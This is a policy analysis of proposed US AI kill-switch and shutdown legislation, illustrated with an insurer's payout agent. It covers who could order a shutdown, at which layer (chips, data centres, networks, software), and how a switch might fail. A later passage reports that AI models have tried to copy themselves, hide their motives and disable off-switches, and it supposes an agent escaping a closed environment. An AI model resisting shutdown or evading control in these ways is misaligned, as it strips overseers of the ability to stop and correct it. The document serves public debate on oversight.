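| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS can order anything from one account's suspension to a full shutdown | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers must build a shutdown mechanism | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Lori Trahan published an outline on 19 November |
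| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Adam Schiff announced it in early December |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary can block a release and issue emergency halting orders | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| California's executive order | Agencies recommend shutoff mechanisms | Recommendations were due on 16 November |

Blocking a model before its release disrupts no deployer, because none relies on it yet. SAFE's emergency halting orders could matter more to the insurer if they covered models already in use. The commerce secretary would get the power to issue these orders almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to start, so the government could order a halt before the draft's evaluation system was running.

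SAFE would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the payout agent wrongly refused a claim, the claimant might then have a case against the model's developer. It is less clear that the insurer would have one, because it is a customer rather than a third party.

The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have stopped states from adding certain obligations of their own. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum, so an American insurer's model could be subject to both a federal order and a state one.

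Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January. The bill had at least 11 cosponsors by 5 October, including two Republicans, according to PolicyRisk. If it doesn't pass in time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but by then Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a Democratic-controlled House. Senators were less hopeful in September. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", according to Stanciuc.

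The British government has refused to take the power to order a shutdown, but a British insurer could still lose access to an American model because of an American order, as Anthropic's customers around the world did in June.

### Who decides, what goes off and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill is clearest about who would use it, naming DHS and the two officials it must consult. The bill is vaguer about what would be shut off, because DHS can choose any proportionate action. It lists the incidents that could justify an order but sets no standard of proof, and no judge has to approve an order before it takes effect.

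In CSET's analysis, Feldgoise and colleagues explain why it is difficult to choose what to switch off. They divide the possible stops into levels, from chips and data centres up to networks and software, each with its own intervention owners. The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an internet address or restricting API access may be enough. If an agent has escaped from a closed environment without its deployer's knowledge, several owners may have to act together and take broader, more disruptive measures.

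Before issuing an order, officials would therefore need to know where the incident comes from, how to end it with the least disruption, who controls the means of doing so, and how to verify that it has worked. Lieu's bill addresses only verification well. Its emergency orders go to the covered company, which is the right recipient if the model itself has to stop. If the payout agent is the problem, the insurer can block its payments before DHS can finish consulting, and the bill does not prevent the insurer from doing so.

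A switch may also fail when officials try to use it. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable off-switches. Lieu's bill treats interference with a shutdown as an incident, which gives DHS grounds to act but doesn't ensure that the switch works. The company would have to make the switch inaccessible to the model, and the bill leaves such technical details to DHS's rules and voluntary standards.

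Others worry that a working switch could itself do damage. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill for this reason. Such harm could plausibly occur if an attacker, or an official acting on bad information, turned off a model that hospitals and power companies depend on. Every customer would then need its fallback at the same time. The bill's gradual measures would reduce this risk if DHS used them, but DHS could order a full shutdown without trying them first.

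Supporters reply that no law currently guarantees that companies can stop their most powerful systems, and that Congress should settle the matter before a crisis occurs. One endorsement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu adds that developers who can shut down their agents will be able to sell them for higher-stakes work. This is plausible for a buyer like the insurer, which would have more reason to trust a payout agent if it knew somebody could stop it. But Bhargava expects companies to object because the controls are costly to build, especially into existing systems.

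Supporters can also argue from the June order that the government can already force a model offline, so the practical choice is between a power with written conditions and one without. Lieu's bill would add a list of incidents, a proportionality requirement, a deadline for answering appeals and a report to Congress. But it would not repeal the export-control powers, so an administration could still use the older law to avoid those conditions.
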